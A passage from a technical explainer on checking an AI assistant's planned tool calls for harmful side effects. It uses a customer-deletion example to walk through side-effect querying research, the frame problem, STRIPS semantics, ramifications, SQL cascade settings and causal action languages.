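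To check a known routine, the checker runs another simulation. It starts from the final state, applies the clerk's usual actions in order, and tests whether they still lead to a printed invoice. This is as fast as checking the assistant's own plan.

Testing whether a goal is still reachable is a planning problem. The clerk might get the invoice through any sequence of available actions, so a program has to find a sequence that works or prove that none exists. It has to solve this PSPACE-complete problem once for every goal on the list, although checking was supposed to avoid it.

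The checker can often skip the search, because the goal is reachable if the clerk's usual routine still works. It needs a planner only for the routines that fail. All three fail in Ada's case, but for the first invoice a planner would quickly find the archive copy. For the other two, under the one-call plan, it would have to show that no copy can be reached by any means. That is easy with Ada's three tools but may be slow with three hundred. If the search runs out of time, the cautious choice is to treat the goal as lost and ask a person.

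### Asking people which changes matter

A checker could also ask the user much earlier. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of an environment into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it doesn't know about either way. The agent leaves the unknown features alone until the user gives permission. Asking about all of them would be "unbearably tedious", so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan.

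In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. On other routes it has to open a door, after either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. The building also contains a third box and another closed door, but no best route would change these, whatever the user allowed, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. To find the relevant features, meaning those that some best route would change, the algorithm plans as if the user allowed everything and notes what the plan changes. It then forbids some of those changes and plans again, until nothing new turns up. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each relevant feature. This example has four relevant features, and so 16 combinations, of which the algorithm could skip 11.

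If the user will answer only one question, about a limited number of features, the robot chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference in value between the plan the robot gets by asking that question and the best plan it could have got by asking another. The maximum is the largest regret across all the possibilities for what the user might allow.

That method improves a safe plan the robot already has. Ada's assistant doesn't have one, because every plan that deletes her also removes invoices from file, and nobody has said whether that is allowed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this situation with an agent that tries to ask as few questions as possible until it either finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists.

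The order of the questions affects how many the agent has to ask. Suppose one plan changes features A and B, and the only other plan changes A and C. The user would allow A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. If the agent starts with A, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both plans at once. If it starts with B or C because the user is more likely to allow them, it needs 2.24. In simulated buildings with up to 14 carpets, the agent asked close to the minimum number of questions when it used the best shortcut for choosing them. Computing the exact minimum took about 41 seconds per question in the largest buildings.

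Asking about one feature at a time can still go wrong. Suppose the assistant asks a manager whether it may take the second invoice off file, and the manager says yes, assuming that the archive has a copy. The assistant now has unconditional permission, so the one-call plan is acceptable and the invoice is lost. The main algorithms in both papers assume that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on another. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues discuss conditional permissions, such as leaving inner doors open as long as the outer ones stay closed, but the number of cases to plan for can then grow as large as the number of states. It would be safer to show the manager the plan's result for each invoice, including whether the archive holds a copy. The checker can get this from the final state.

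Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022) that stopping whenever side effects are unavoidable is too strict for many jobs. A user might accept some dirt on a rug if the alternative takes ten times as long. Their agent learns a penalty for each side effect from feedback, then minimizes the penalties while limiting how much its performance on the main task can drop.

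Each kind of feedback in the study has a drawback. Isolated actions can be hard to approve or reject without seeing what the agent is doing overall. Correcting the agent as it works requires constant supervision. Demonstrating the task is easier, but the agent learns nothing about situations the demonstrations don't cover. In simulations on small grids, approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions substantially reduced side effects after 500 queries, and some tests used 7,000. A manager is unlikely to answer 500 questions about deleting customers. The agent may also cause some side effects while it is still learning, so the method is meant for those that are undesirable but not critical to safety. The only copy of an invoice probably needs stricter protection.

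Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to reduce the work of giving feedback. They estimate how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how likely the user is to provide it, and they concentrate the questions on situations where the agent's predictions have been most wrong. Their experiments used simulated feedback and assumed that any answer was accurate. They left studies with real users for later.

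### Changes that the model cannot express

An agent can learn from feedback only if it can represent what the feedback is about. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a robot that pushes a box and may dirty a rug. They removed the type of floor surface from the robot's description of its situation, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. Pushing the box was acceptable in some places and unacceptable in others, but the robot could no longer tell these places apart. It therefore couldn't link the objections with the rug, and it became worse at avoiding the damage.

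The planning measures have the same limit. Klassen and McIlraith note that something missing from the goal may also be missing from the model's vocabulary. In the example, the goal doesn't mention Ada's subscription, and the model has no fluent for it. If `delete_customer` cancels the subscription, the count of changes is still three, nobody can add "the subscription stays active" to the list of goals to preserve, and the assistant has no feature to ask the manager about.

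A company could take its fluents from the columns of its database, which would cover much more than a model written for one task. But then a single deletion might change dozens of fluents that nobody cares about, leaving people more changes to sort through. The model would still miss some changes that happen outside the database. If deleting Ada's account also sends her an automatic email, the checker can't detect the email unless the model has a fluent for it.

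## Can a checker assume that whatever is not declared stays the same?

When the checker simulated the deletion of Ada's record, it removed four facts from the state and kept all the others. In a real company, the others would include thousands of facts about other customers. The declaration of `delete_customer` doesn't state that those facts stay the same. That assumption is built into the transition rule, and every result the checker gives depends on it.

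### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969, while trying to express actions in mathematical logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a phone number and then dials it. To prove that the call would go through, they had to add an assumption that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, because their description of looking up a number didn't imply this.

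Logic alone does not guarantee that a property stays the same when no declared effect changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of painting a red object blue and then moving it from the house to the garden. One formula gives the effect of painting on an object's color, and another gives the effect of moving on its position. Together they imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its color.

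The obvious remedy is to write down what each action leaves alone. Logicians call these statements frame axioms. If the company has another customer named Ben, two of the frame axioms for deleting Ada would be:

```
if on-file(ben) is true before delete_customer(ada), it is true afterward
if archived(inv2) is false before delete_customer(ada), it is false afterward
```

Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that describing what actions leave unchanged takes about 2 × A × F statements for A actions and F fluents, since each pair of an action and a fluent needs one statement for when the fluent is true and one for when it is false. A company with 20 tools and 50 kinds of fluent would need up to about 2 × 20 × 50 = 2,000 statements, minus a few for the changes the tools do make. A 21st tool would add up to 100 more. A 51st fluent would add at most 40, but someone would have to find out how each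 of the 20 tools affects it.

### What STRIPS takes for granted

STRIPS needs none of these statements, because its rule for computing the next state copies every fact that isn't on a list. In *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, McCarthy (1985) wrote this rule as a single logical axiom.

The axiom describes how a program updates its own record of the world. In 1987, Vladimir Lifschitz worked out what has to be true of the real actions for that record to stay correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, later wrote out the theory for a program that checks proofs. In their version, in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a declaration is sound if the real action can run whenever the precondition holds, and if it then meets these conditions:

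- Every fact that was true and is not in Del is still true.
- Every fact that was false and is not in Add is still false.
- Every fact in Add is true.
- Every fact in Del that is not also in Add is false.

If the initial state is correct and every declaration in the plan is sound, the theorem guarantees that the real actions can run in order and that the computed final state matches the real one. The first two conditions are equivalent to the frame axioms, so all 2,000 statements still have to be true, even though people using STRIPS don't have to write them.

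Abdulaziz and Lammich also prove that every well-formed action in the basic part of PDDL is sound. But in that proof, the "real" action is the one the lists define. To show that the declaration of `delete_customer` is sound, someone would have to examine the company's code and database.

McCarthy's note also reports Lifschitz's observation that adding a true fact to the state can make the system worse. Suppose someone introduces a fluent `safe(i)` as shorthand for "on file or archived" and marks all three of Ada's invoices as safe. These entries are true at the start. But `delete_customer` declares no effect on `safe`, so after the one-call plan the computed state still lists the second and third invoices as safe. If the company has rewritten its rule in terms of `safe`, the plan now passes. It would be better for the checker to compute `safe` from the other two fluents each time.

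A missing deletion sometimes shows up as a contradiction. In an example from Foo, Peppas and Zhang's *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, an action moves block d from block f to the table, but its author forgets to delete the fact that d is on f. Block d is then both on the table and on f, and f counts as clear although d is on it. Foo and colleagues use such clashes to suggest constraints: what an action adds and what it deletes should usually not be true together. This could help with a tool that replaces a customer's address, where a missing deletion would leave the customer with two addresses. It would not help with `delete_customer`, which adds no facts that could clash with the ones its author forgot to delete.

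### Why "as little change as possible" gave wrong answers

Many logicians wanted a general principle from which to derive what an event leaves unchanged. McCarthy proposed assuming that as little as possible is abnormal, where a fact is abnormal with respect to an event if the event stops it from being true. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university.

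A person is alive at the start. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. Hanks and McDermott used four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterward, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. A fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it.

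Waiting is supposed to change nothing, and no axiom gives it an effect. The story must still contain at least one abnormality, because if every fact persisted up to the shot, the gun would be loaded and the shot would kill, which is itself an abnormality. The logic therefore selects the versions of the story whose abnormalities can't be reduced any further.

Working forward in time gives the expected version. The person stays alive and the gun stays loaded during the wait, and then the shot kills the person. But one can also work backward from the assumption that nothing abnormal happens at the shot. The person then survives, so by axiom 3 the gun was not loaded when the shot was taken. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

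| Version | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | "alive", at the shot |
| Unexpected | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive | "loaded", during the wait |

Each version has one abnormality that can't be removed. A conclusion follows only if it is true in both versions, so the logic can't establish whether the person is dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other logics for default reasoning.

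A software agent could run into the same problem. Suppose a manager approves deleting a customer named Ada, the assistant waits for the nightly backup, and it then calls a tool that deletes a customer only if the approval is still in place. A checker that looked for the least change could conclude either that the tool deleted Ada's record or that the approval lapsed overnight for no reason and her record is still on file.

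People prefer the expected version because they follow events from earlier to later. Yoav Shoham built this preference into a logic in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right answer here, but noted that if years passed between the loading and the shot, one could reasonably assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that if each kind of problem needs its own preference, the preference is the real theory and the logic adds little.

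Their result did not rule out every form of default. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that they had not tested the rule Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, that a fact persists if it is consistent to assume so. Reiter's rule later became a basis for practical systems in logic programming, where effects can be written as one-way rules. For example, a program can use an effect rule to derive a death from a loaded gun and a shot, but it can't use the same rule to infer from survival that the gun was unloaded.

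A checker that simulates a plan forward with add and delete lists also reaches the correct outcome. Waiting has two empty lists, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired. The checker assumes that nothing changes unless an action in the plan has a declared effect on it, so it never has to choose between two versions of events.

### Listing every way a fact can change

Reiter's best-known solution, from 1991, makes that assumption explicit. Others had part of the idea earlier. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with a 1987 axiom stating that if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. Because the axiom allows only that explanation for the change, a robot that is holding an object and does anything else must still be holding it afterward.

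Reiter's version can be derived in a few lines. Take any fluent f. Let γ⁺(a, s) mean that action a makes f true when someone performs it in state s, and let γ⁻(a, s) mean that it makes f false. The two never hold together. There are four statements to start from:

```
1. If γ⁺(a, s), then f is true after a.
2. If γ⁻(a, s), then f is false after a.
3. If f is false in s but true after a, then γ⁺(a, s).
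4. If f is true in s but false after a, then γ⁻(a, s).
```

Statements 1 and 2 are ordinary effects. Statements 3 and 4 add that f has no other way to change.

Suppose f is true after a. If it was false before, γ⁺ must hold, by statement 3. If it was true before, γ⁻ can't hold, because by statement 2 it would have made f false. In the other direction, if γ⁺ holds, then f is true afterward by statement 1. And if f was true before and γ⁻ doesn't hold, f is still true afterward, because by statement 4 only γ⁻ could have ended it. Together these give the successor state axiom:

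```
f is true after a   if and only if
    γ⁺(a, s),  or  f is true in s and not γ⁻(a, s)
```

In words, a fluent holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS has nearly the same form, with the add list in place of γ⁺ and the delete list in place of γ⁻. Neither of the assistant's two tools can put a record on file, so for Ada's case the axiom for `on-file` has no γ⁺ part:

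```
on-file(x) is true after a   if and only if
    on-file(x) is true before a,
    a is not delete_customer(x), and
    a is not delete_customer(c) for any customer c with issued-to(x, c)
```

The company with 20 tools and 50 fluents now needs 50 of these axioms instead of 2,000 statements. The axiom implies that Ben's record stays on file when the assistant deletes Ada's, so the company doesn't need a separate statement about Ben.

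*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the problem of writing down what an action leaves unchanged, which these axioms solve, from the problem of reasoning with that information. A program that used the axioms to work out the whole next state would have to derive each unchanged fact again at every step. A checker with add and delete lists avoids most of this work, since it can change the listed facts in memory and leave the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this approach the "sleeping dog" strategy and considers the technical frame problem more or less solved.

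All of this depends on statements 3 and 4, which are true only if somebody has listed every way f can change. Brachman and Levesque begin their account of a solution by assuming that the author has written down all the effects. In a textbook domain, this is true by definition, because the blocks do only what the textbook specifies. A company's tools, however, already exist and may have effects that nobody has listed.

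### Removing one line

Suppose the author of the declaration for `delete_customer` doesn't know about the invoices:

```lisp
(:action delete_customer
   :parameters (?c - customer)
   :precondition (on-file ?c)
   :effect (not (on-file ?c)))
```

This would be an easy mistake to make. The declaration fits the tool's description, "Permanently deletes a customer record", and even the tool's code might not mention invoices if the database removes them by itself. The checker then tests the one-call plan as before:

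| | Predicted state | Real state |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's record | off file | off file |
| First invoice | on file and archived | archived only |
| Second and third invoices | on file | lost |
| The company's rule | holds | broken |

The precondition holds and the predicted state satisfies the rule and the goal, so the plan passes. The checker calculates correctly, but nothing in the declaration shows that an effect is missing, because an author who had checked the invoices and found no effect on them would have written the same declaration.

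The omission also makes the measures of side effects inaccurate. The checker now predicts no side effects for the one-call plan instead of three, and two for the safer plan instead of five. A checker that preferred fewer changes would steer the assistant toward the harmful plan with more confidence than before. Protecting the clerk's goals wouldn't help either, because the clerk could still print every invoice in the predicted state.

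Which mistakes in a declaration are dangerous depends on the rule being checked. The company's rule needs certain facts to remain true, so a bad plan can get through if the declaration omits a deletion or includes an addition that doesn't really happen. If the author instead forgot that `archive_invoice` adds an archive copy, the checker would reject a good plan, and somebody would probably notice and fix the declaration. For a rule that needs facts to remain false, such as "no invoice is public", the dangerous mistakes are a missing addition and a declared deletion that doesn't really happen.

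Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the broader question of how to decide which beliefs to update after an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The cup's location has changed and the room temperature has not, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Jerry Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant, and compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers such objections only superficially related to the technical problem. The philosophers' question doesn't arise while a checker runs, because the checker uses only a fixed list of fluents and declarations. It does arise for the people who write that list, and they may overlook indirect effects like the spoon's movement.

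### What surely changes and what may change

So far, the effect list has been used both to plan what an action will achieve and to check what it might damage. Planning needs the changes that are certain to happen, but checking needs every change that could happen, including those that depend on conditions nobody has modelled. Suppose the company's system deletes a customer's invoices only if they are more than seven years old, and the model has no fluent for age. The checker then has to allow for the invoices being deleted, even though a planner can't rely on it.

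Software engineers have the same difficulty when they specify what a procedure must do. A typical specification has a precondition and a postcondition, which must be true when the procedure ends. For `delete_customer(ada)`, the postcondition might be that Ada is off file, but a procedure that deleted every customer in the database would also satisfy it. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) attributes this to the lack of a good way to express that a procedure changes only what it has to. The paper proposes statements like 3 and 4 above, which list, for each thing that can change, the procedures that could explain the change. To write such a statement about invoices, an engineer has to ask what could take an invoice off file. An engineer who asks that is more likely to notice that `delete_customer` can do so than one who asks what `delete_customer`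 does.

Another approach is a "modifies" clause, which many specification languages have in some form. It lists what a procedure is allowed to change:

```
delete_customer(c)
    requires  on-file(c)
    modifies  on-file(c), and on-file(i) for every invoice i issued to c
    ensures   not on-file(c)
```

The `ensures` line specifies what must be true when the procedure finishes, and the `modifies` line lists what the procedure may change. The procedure need not change everything listed, but it must not change anything else. The verifier built into the programming language Dafny rejects a method whose code might write outside its `modifies` clause. Code that calls the method has to allow for any change within the clause, except where the `ensures` line determines the result.

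Type-and-effect systems let a compiler work out similar limits. In *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988), Lucassen and Gifford gave each expression an effect as well as a type. The type describes the value that the expression may return, and the effect describes how it may read or change regions of memory. If an expression writes to a region only when some test succeeds, its effect still includes the write, because the compiler can't determine the test's result in advance. The effect of a larger expression combines the effects of its parts. Lucassen and Gifford wanted to find which parts of a program could safely run at the same time. Two expressions can't interfere if neither writes to a region that the other uses. By this test, archiving Ada's invoice and deleting Ada do interfere.

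For agents, this kind of limit is a footprint, a declared bound on the resources a tool may read or write. Only the writing part matters for predicting changes. Let May(a) be the set of fluents that action a may change. It has to include everything on the add and delete lists, and it can include more. To use it, the checker needs a third value besides true and false:

```
after action a, fluent f is
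    true         if f is in Add(a)
    false        if f is in Del(a) but not in Add(a)
    unknown      if f is in May(a) but on neither list
    as before    if f is not in May(a)
```

The plan passes only if the goal and the rules hold no matter what the unknown facts turn out to be. An invoice whose live copy is "unknown" still satisfies the company's rule if it has an archive copy. If it has no archive copy, the plan does not pass.

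The footprint can make up for a gap in the effect list. Suppose the declaration still lists only one certain effect, that the customer goes off file, but now has a footprint as well. The result depends on how wide the footprint is:

| Footprint of `delete_customer(ada)` | Delete Ada at once | Archive two invoices, then delete |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ada's own record | passes, and two invoices are lost | passes |
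| Ada's record and all invoices issued to her | stopped | passes |
| Every record in the live database | stopped | stopped if any other customer has an unarchived invoice |

The middle footprint gives the right answer for both plans. Its author only had to suspect that the tool might affect invoices, and didn't need to know whether it deletes them, keeps them, or deletes only the old ones. The widest footprint is also a correct limit on what the tool can change, but it would make the tool almost unusable, because the checker could never rule out that deleting Ada destroys one of Ben's invoices. If a footprint is too narrow, the checker will again assume that something stays the same when the tool may change it.

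But a footprint can't replace the add and delete lists. If `archive_invoice` declared only a footprint, the archive copy would be "unknown" after the call, and the checker would reject the plan that archives the invoices first. Without a delete list for `delete_customer`, the checker couldn't confirm that the plan removes Ada.

A footprint still implies that everything outside it stays the same. In Dafny, the verifier can check this because it has the code. An agent usually calls a tool that runs on somebody else's server, so the checker has only the declaration. If the person writing that declaration isn't sure whether the tool changes the invoices, they should include the invoices in the footprint, because a needless warning does less harm than a lost invoice.

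## What happens when one change causes another?

A footprint protects the invoices only if its author suspects that the tool might affect them. If the tool deletes only the customer's row, and a database that somebody else set up years ago then removes the invoices automatically, the author may have no reason to suspect it.

Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997) describes a longer chain. Someone flips a switch and a light goes off. In the dark, a person runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the imploding set triggers the fire alarm. Nobody would want to list all this among the effects of flipping a switch. A solution to the ramification problem would let people describe only the direct effects and derive the indirect ones, called ramifications, from general knowledge of how facts depend on each other. Ginsberg and Smith suggested the problem's name with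 a 1987 thesis by Finger in mind, but Thielscher points out that Finger was working on a different problem, using the logical consequences of a goal to shorten the search for a plan.

Weld and Etzioni avoided the problem by making authors list every change. The alternative starts from domain constraints, which are rules that every state must satisfy. Ada's company has this one:

```
if on-file(i) and issued-to(i, c), then on-file(c)
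```

In other words, an invoice in the live database can't name a customer who isn't there. The database enforces this domain constraint, so the assistant can't break it, whereas a checker has to watch for violations of the archiving rule. When Ada's record is removed, something else in the database therefore has to change too, and the checker has to identify that change.

### Two latches and a suitcase

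Lin (1995) argued in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* that constraints on which facts can be true together are too weak to determine an action's indirect effects. Lin's example was a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens it whenever both latches are up. The constraint is that if both latches are up, the suitcase is open. Suppose someone lifts latch 1 when latch 2 is already up and the suitcase is closed.

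A natural way to work out the rest is to change as little as possible. Marianne Winslett made this precise in 1988. The next state must include the action's direct effects and satisfy the constraints, and no other such state may get by with only some of the same changes. Two states pass this test:

| | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | down | up | closed |
| Expected result | up | up | open |
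| Unexpected result | up | down | closed |

When the latch is lifted, either the suitcase opens or the other latch drops. Each result needs one change besides the lifted latch, and the constraint doesn't favor either. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, shows the same fault with a light controlled by two switches, where flipping one switch can apparently flip the other.

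Ada's case is worse. For each of her three invoices, the database could either remove the invoice or erase its reference to Ada. That makes eight possible results, all minimal by Winslett's test. In six of them, the company loses at least one unarchived invoice.

### Cascade, set null or restrict

The company doesn't have to guess, because somebody made this choice when setting up the database. In SQL, the standard language for relational databases, the definition of the invoice table might contain this line:

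```sql
customer_id  integer  references customer (id)  on delete cascade
```

The word `references` sets up the domain constraint. The words after `on delete` determine what the database does with a customer's invoices when someone deletes that customer.

| Setting | Delete Ada at once | Archive two invoices, then delete Ada |
|---|---|---|
| `cascade` | Ada and her invoices go, and two invoices are lost | Ada and her invoices go, and nothing is lost |
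| `set null` | Ada goes, and her invoices stay without a customer | the same, plus two archive copies |
| `restrict` | the database refuses | the database refuses the last step |

The last row means that the deletion in the repaired plan from earlier still fails under `restrict`, because archiving an invoice makes a copy and leaves the original on file. The assistant would first need a tool for removing single invoices.

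The constraint is the same in all three rows. It produces a ramification under `cascade` and a qualification under `restrict`. A qualification is an extra precondition that nobody listed, in this case that the customer must have no invoices on file. Lin and Reiter separated constraints into these two kinds in *State Constraints Revisited* (1994), as Ginsberg and Smith had done earlier.

*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) simplifies an example in which an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is already yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow too. This is impossible if the decree is a qualification constraint, but if it is a ramification constraint, painting the first block yellow changes the color of the second.

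The decree is a prohibition, like the company's archiving rule, and it shows what could happen if somebody misclassified the archiving rule as a ramification constraint. "Every invoice is on file or archived" would then have to stay true whatever the assistant did. When the deletion took the second invoice off file, the checker would use the rule to infer that an archive copy had appeared, and it would pass the one-call plan that the rule was supposed to stop. Nothing in the formula prevents this mistake, so the author has to declare which kind of constraint it is and, for a ramification, which fact changes to keep it true.

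### Laws that run one way

McCain and Turner replaced constraints with causal laws, written φ ⇒ ψ. McCain reads such a law as "whenever φ is true, ψ is caused to be true". The suitcase needs this law:

```
up(latch1) and up(latch2)  ⇒  open
```

An ordinary "if ... then" statement also lets one reason backward. If the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up, then when it is closed and latch 1 is up, latch 2 must be down. That inference is sound for a suitcase one is looking at, but it doesn't mean that anything pushes latch 2 down. The causal law allows only the forward inference, from both latches being up to the suitcase being open.

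To find the result of an action, let S be the old state, S′ a proposed new state and E the action's direct effects. States here list the false facts as well as the true ones. The proposal is acceptable if

```
S′ = all the facts that follow from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E by logic and the causal laws
```

S ∩ S′ contains the facts that haven't changed, which need no explanation. Everything else in S′ must be a direct effect or follow from a law. In the expected result for the suitcase, latch 2 is unchanged, latch 1 is up as a direct effect, and the suitcase is open because of the law. In the unexpected result, nothing explains why latch 2 is down, so the test rejects that result. The test also rejects the state where both latches are up and the suitcase is still closed, because the law implies that the suitcase is open.

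The three database settings then become three different laws:

```
cascade:    not on-file(c) and issued-to(i, c)   ⇒  not on-file(i)
set null:   not on-file(c) and on-file(i)        ⇒  not issued-to(i, c)
restrict:   not on-file(c) and on-file(i)
                and issued-to(i, c)              ⇒  false
```

All three exclude exactly the same states. With the `restrict` law, deleting Ada leads to a contradiction or an unexplained change in every proposed state. The method therefore accepts no next state, which is how it represents an action that can't be performed.

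A fourth law would also exclude the same states: `on-file(i) and issued-to(i, c) ⇒ on-file(c)`. If the assistant restored one of Ada's old invoices from a backup, this law would bring back her customer record as well. McCain gives the example of a turkey that can walk only if it is alive. Written the wrong way round, this law implies that one can revive a dead turkey by enticing it to walk. McCain wants authors to choose a law by asking whether it is true, not what it would imply. Judging this takes common sense for the turkey, but for a foreign key (the database term for the `references` line), the author can look up the setting.

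The method assumes that the list of laws is complete. If whoever wrote Ada's model left out both the constraint and the cascade law, the one-call plan would pass, just as it did when the effect was missing from the declaration. If they knew about the constraint but not its setting, and entered it as `restrict`, the checker would wrongly predict that the database will refuse the deletion, and would stop the plan. Somebody would then look into it while the invoices still existed. So `restrict` is the sensible default for any constraint whose setting nobody has checked.

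"Is caused" is deliberately weaker than "causes". McCain gives the example of a switch that turns on lights A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so a law from A to B is true even though A doesn't affect B. Such laws are good enough for prediction and planning, but they can mislead when a checker has to explain a problem. Suppose deleting a customer removes both the invoices and a mailing address, and someone has written a law from the missing address to the missing invoices. The prediction is right, but an agent given this law as the explanation might try to save the invoices by keeping the address.

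### States or events?

Lin's solution adds a predicate, `Caused(p, v, s)`, which means that something unspecified causes fact p to have the truth value v in situation s. Lin writes rules such as "if both latches are up in s, then `Caused(open, true, s)`". *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* groups Lin's predicate with the laws above because both distinguish between a fact being true and being caused.

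Researchers disagreed about what "caused" means here. In an online debate about the paper *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, Grünwald (1998) asked whether the suitcase is open because the latches are up, or because somebody put them up. Grünwald preferred to model interventions, arguing that one can usually tell whether an intervention has taken place. Vladimir Lifschitz defended Lin with an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which gravity, which is not an event, explains why a table presses on the rug. Erik Sandewall wondered why one formalism had to cover both cases.

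Databases contain both effects that respond to events and results that depend only on the current state. A page that lists every customer with an unpaid invoice is an example of the second kind. A cascade is an example of the first, because it runs when someone deletes a record. If somebody switched off the constraint during a bulk import, the database might now hold invoices that name customers who don't exist. The cascade won't remove them, because no one is deleting anything. The cascade law above refers only to the state, so it implies that these invoices can't be on file.

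### Which change came first

Thielscher's rules, called causal relationships, refer to changes. The cascade becomes:

```
not on-file(c)  causes  not on-file(i)  if  issued-to(i, c)
```

To use such rules, a checker keeps the ordinary transition rule and treats its result as provisional:

1. Apply the add and delete lists, and record the changes.
2. Look for a relationship whose cause is among the recorded changes, whose condition holds, and whose effect isn't true yet. Make the effect true and record it too.
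3. Repeat until the state satisfies every domain constraint.
4. If no relationship applies and a constraint is still broken, conclude that the action can't be performed.

Step 1 takes Ada's record off file, which breaks the constraint for all three invoices. The relationship then applies once per invoice, and the state is consistent again. The checker should wait until then to test the company's archiving rule, and it finds that two invoices are lost.

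Authors supply the constraints and "influence information", a list of pairs in which a change to the first fluent may directly affect the second, and a program derives the relationships. The constraint on invoices fails only when the invoice is on file, it names the customer, and the customer is not on file. The program considers each of these three facts as the latest change and each of the other two as the fact that changes in response, then keeps only those of the six combinations that are on the list. For `cascade`, the author lists the pair "customer on file, invoice on file" and gets the relationship above. For `set null`, the pair is "customer on file, invoice names customer". For `restrict`, the author lists no pairs.

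Recording the changes matters when the same constraint should cause a further change in one case and block the action in another. Suppose the setting is `set null`, Ada has been deleted, and the assistant tries to restore one of her invoices with her customer number still on it. A real database rejects this, because `on delete` applies only to deletions and the invoice refers to a customer who doesn't exist. The `set null` law from the previous list wrongly predicts success, because it is satisfied by a state in which the invoice is back with its customer field empty. Thielscher's relationship doesn't apply, because the current action didn't remove the customer, so the checker correctly predicts a refusal. In Thielscher's own example, opening a trapdoor under a turkey kills it, but the turkey is too alert to walk onto an open trapdoor, so the same constraint has an effect in the first case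 and prevents the action in the second.

Earlier researchers had tried a simpler method. They sorted fluents into those that tend to persist, such as switches, and those that tend to change in response to other fluents, such as lights. Thielscher's counterexample was a circuit in which a relay pulls one of the switches open. That switch fits neither category because it controls a light and the relay controls it. An invoice has the same problem, since it changes in response to its customer and its line items change in response to it.

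Separate rules also keep the description short. If one switch is part of n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, listing every combination of effects takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions of the action. Thielscher's method takes 4n relationships, so ten circuits need 40 relationships instead of 2,048 action descriptions. Adding a constraint leaves the existing relationships unchanged.

The order in which changes propagate can affect the result. In another of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch completes the path to a bulb and also activates a relay that breaks that path. The bulb may flash, and a detector that stays on once triggered by light may or may not register the flash. Minimal change allows only the result in which the detector stays off, which Thielscher calls too optimistic. Similar races happen in software. Suppose two services react to a customer's deletion, one by removing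 the invoices and the other by copying any remaining invoices to the accounts department. If nothing fixes their order, the accounts department might get three invoices or none, and a careful checker would pass the plan only if both outcomes were acceptable.

Whoever declares an action's effects also has to decide where the action ends. Under Thielscher's informal guideline, one step covers everything that happens until somebody could intervene. The cascade is therefore part of the deletion, because the database completes both together. An email sent an hour later is a separate event, and a plan checker needs some way to represent events that aren't in the plan.

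### The action languages B and C

Action languages are compact notations for such models. In language B, the cascade takes one line for the direct effect and another for the indirect one:

```
delete_customer(c) causes not on-file(c)
not on-file(i) if not on-file(c), issued-to(i, c)
```

The second line isn't tied to a particular tool, so it also applies to any tool the company adds later, such as `merge_customers` or `purge_inactive`. The new tool's author describes what it does to customer records, and the effects on invoices are derived from the second line. With conditional effects in PDDL, as in the first version of `delete_customer`, each tool's author has to remember to include the effects on invoices.

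B assumes that every fluent persists unless something changes it. Language C drops this assumption and allows a transition only if every fact in the new state has a cause, so anyone writing a description in C has to declare which fluents persist. The declaration is a causal law that McCain had used in an earlier language. Under this law, a fact that was true and is still true is caused to be true. C abbreviates the law to `inertial f`.

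This takes more writing, but it covers things that change without anyone acting. For example, a manager's approval might lapse overnight. In C, the author can declare that approvals persist and add a law under which a missing approval needs no further explanation. The approval can then either persist or lapse at each step, and the checker has to consider both outcomes. If the author forgets to declare persistence for some fluent and no other law covers it, the model has no next state. The author will notice this the first time anyone runs the checker, whereas a forgotten effect in B can go unnoticed for years.

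### Derived predicates

PDDL has a feature for facts that depend entirely on other facts. An earlier example had a fluent `safe(i)`, which went out of date because `delete_customer` declared no effect on it. As a derived predicate, it can't go out of date:

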